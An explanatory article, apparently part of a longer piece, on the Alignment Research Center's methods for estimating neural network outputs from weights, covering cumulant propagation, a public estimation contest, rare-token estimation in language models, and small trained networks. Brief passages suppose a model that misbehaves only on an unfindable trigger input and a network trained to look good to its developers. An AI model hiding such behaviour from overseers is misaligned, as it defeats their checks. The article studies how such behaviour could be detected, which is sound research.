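As with the catastrophe of probability 10⁻¹⁸, always answering 0 beats N runs of sampling when an event's probability is below 1/N. To see whether their method does better, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 only when its input exceeds 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, which took about as many operations as 5,695 runs. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/5,695, or about one in 570,000, the method's typical relative error was below 30%, compared with about 1,000% for plain sampling. The method was more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695, where no method did much better than always answering 0.

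Third-order cumulants matter more in the tails than near the mean. A standard normal value exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Making the distribution slightly lopsided, with a third-order cumulant of 0.1, raises that probability by about 0.00059, or 44%, according to the first correction. Wu and colleagues also estimated the first three cumulants by sampling and extrapolated to the tail. This method came second, which suggests that calculating the cumulants from the weights was more accurate than estimating them from samples.

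### Deep networks and a public contest

Sampling errors do not grow with the number of layers L, but errors in cumulant propagation do, because each layer's calculation starts from an approximate description of the previous layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. At K = 3, going from 8 layers to 32 would multiply that bound by 64. The method also performs poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. It is an open problem whether any deductive method can match sampling on very deep or narrow random networks.

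In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to find better estimation methods. Entrants write a program that receives a random network's weights and estimates the average value of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling, although the centre strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use it. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, multiplies each squared error by the share of the computing budget used, or by one half if that share is smaller.

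According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first prize round quadrupled the depth of the networks in the warm-up. The second round made them wider and shallower again:

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers divided by width |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| first | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| second | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

In each round, the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first round tended to be variations of sampling. For the second round, which closed to entries in October, the organisers changed the dimensions to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

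*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey, explains how sampling won. Several teams ran the networks on a set of 66,048 very evenly spread inputs and saved computation by skipping neurons that never seemed to activate. One participant proved that, by a standard measure for very wide random networks, no fixed set of that many inputs could do more than about 0.02% better if the weights assigned to the inputs were non-negative. Any larger gain in accuracy must therefore come from something other than a better fixed set, such as using the network's own weights.

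One team improved cumulant propagation by compressing the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers. On 30 test networks, this cut the final error by 77% compared with tracking three orders, and by 48% compared with tracking four, while using about 1/200 of the computation needed to track four. The error was still 7.9 times that of running the networks on the evenly spread inputs. The team had also tuned its formula on 160 other networks, so the estimate was not purely deductive.

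The same team had more success combining deduction with sampling. It calculated the averages in the ninth layer from the weights, then used their difference from the sampled averages to correct the sampled result in the last layer. This lowered the error by 17.6%. Deduction helped because it covered only the first part of the network, before its approximations became too inaccurate.

### Rare outputs of language models

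All of these networks had random weights. The Alignment Research Center's first experiments on trained networks were about rare events in small language models. In a study published in 2025, Gabriel Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would output a given unlikely token (a word or word fragment) next. The centre describes the setting as a simple one where the model always outputs its top-scoring token, so only the input is random.

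The study compared two approaches. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that tend to produce the token, draws them more often than usual, and corrects for this in the average. For example, if the token can appear only after inputs that contain a certain word, and one input in 1,000 contains it, one can sample only those inputs and divide the token's frequency among them by 1,000. *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal values, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often the model would produce the token.

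Hilton recounts in *Low probability estimation* that activation extrapolation beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling. This result is only indirect evidence about deductive estimates, because extrapolation fits a distribution to sampled runs and assumes that the unseen runs follow it. Importance sampling works by finding inputs that lead to the rare output, so it would fail for a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of a number nobody can factor. After this study, the centre turned to random networks as a simpler case.

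### Networks with one trained layer

The Alignment Research Center's most direct theoretical work on training concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and gradient descent trains the second. *Competing with sampling* explains why the center does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks. If the second-layer weights can take any values, the largest cumulants of the result need not be the low-order ones, so a method that drops high-order cumulants may drop the most important ones.

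Its alternative treats the value just before the final activation function as a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation π lists the polynomial's coefficients, which the centre believes an explainer could learn alongside the network. If the hidden layer has more neurons than there are runs in the budget, π can hold all the coefficients the estimator needs. The cumulants of the final value are then infinite sums of products of these coefficients.

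The difficulty is computing those sums in time. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. If the layer is large but not enormous, the estimator has to recognise and skip negligible terms. In November 2025 the centre reported substantial progress on this but no full solution. It was also unsure how the method would perform in practice, since such a complex algorithm might be slower than sampling.

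### Very small trained networks

Another way to make the problem easier is to use a smaller network. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) is a collection of small networks trained to perform algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The centre did not fully understand the next largest one it studied in depth, which has 432 parameters, despite substantial effort.

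By comparison, the random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers have 327,680 weights, and cumulant propagation estimates their average outputs well. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training, partly because fully understanding a network is a stricter standard than estimating its average output. The networks in *AlgZoo* are also necessarily narrow, and cumulant propagation works poorly on narrow networks even when their weights are random. Some of the *AlgZoo* networks are recurrent, which means they apply the same weights at every step. The centre expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than the ones it has solved, because reusing weights allows more structure to arise by chance.

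The collection shows that a trained network can be hard even with few parameters, but not how much of the difficulty comes from training. A fairer test would compare trained and random networks of the same shape, using the same estimator and budget.

### Training on a deductive estimate

In a very small test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a student network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network with hidden layers of width 16. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on a sample of inputs. Wu and colleagues instead adjusted them to reduce an estimate of the average error over all inputs, which they calculated by tracking the means and covariances of both networks together.

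The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used a similar number of operations per step. One possible reason is that the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and the student's weights became less random as it learned. Another is that sampling errors point in a different direction at each step and tend to cancel, whereas a deductive estimate may repeat the same error. The experiment shows that the estimates can still be useful once training has begun, but it is weak evidence about larger networks or longer training.

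### Whether the results carry over

Random networks are uninteresting, and easy for cumulant propagation, because their weights have no learned structure. Relations among three or more neurons are therefore weak, and the method can ignore most of them. Training can create the relations that the method ignores. For instance, it could make one neuron return the product of two others, like C = AB in the earlier example, where every covariance is 0 and only the third-order cumulant shows the connection.

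Tracking every higher-order relation among neurons would be impractical, because a layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million groups of three, and larger groups are far more numerous. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an explanation could be used to identify which of these relations matter, with a small update after each training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network begins with random weights, and the update is the inductive step. The center expects the inductive step to be much harder and has no general method for it.

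The success on random weights shows that reasoning from a network's weights can beat running the network, even when the network is too complicated for an exact calculation. This is good evidence for one part of the matching sampling principle. The tests provide almost no evidence for the part about explanations, because the explanation π was empty in all of them. Apart from the partial results on two layers, no one has tested whether short explanations exist for trained networks, or whether anyone can find them as fast as training creates the structure.

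Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, but realistic inputs are harder to handle because nobody has a formula for, say, the messages people send to a chatbot. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center suggests learning about the inputs from examples while still analysing the network deductively. Its reason is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the inputs that way.

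A simple case shows how this could help. Suppose the inputs are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, whose true value is 0, and a program returns 1 when its input exceeds 2. To estimate how often it returns 1, one can run it on T examples and count, or use the examples to estimate the mean and then calculate the probability that an input exceeds 2. The squared error is about 0.022/T for counting and 0.0029/T for calculating, so calculating needs roughly an eighth as many examples. But calculating requires knowing that the inputs are normal, and no such simple family is available for real text. The centre had spent very little time on this problem by June 2026.

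In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to the centre as executive director in 2026, divides the remaining uncertainty into two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. The second is that finding an explanation for what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
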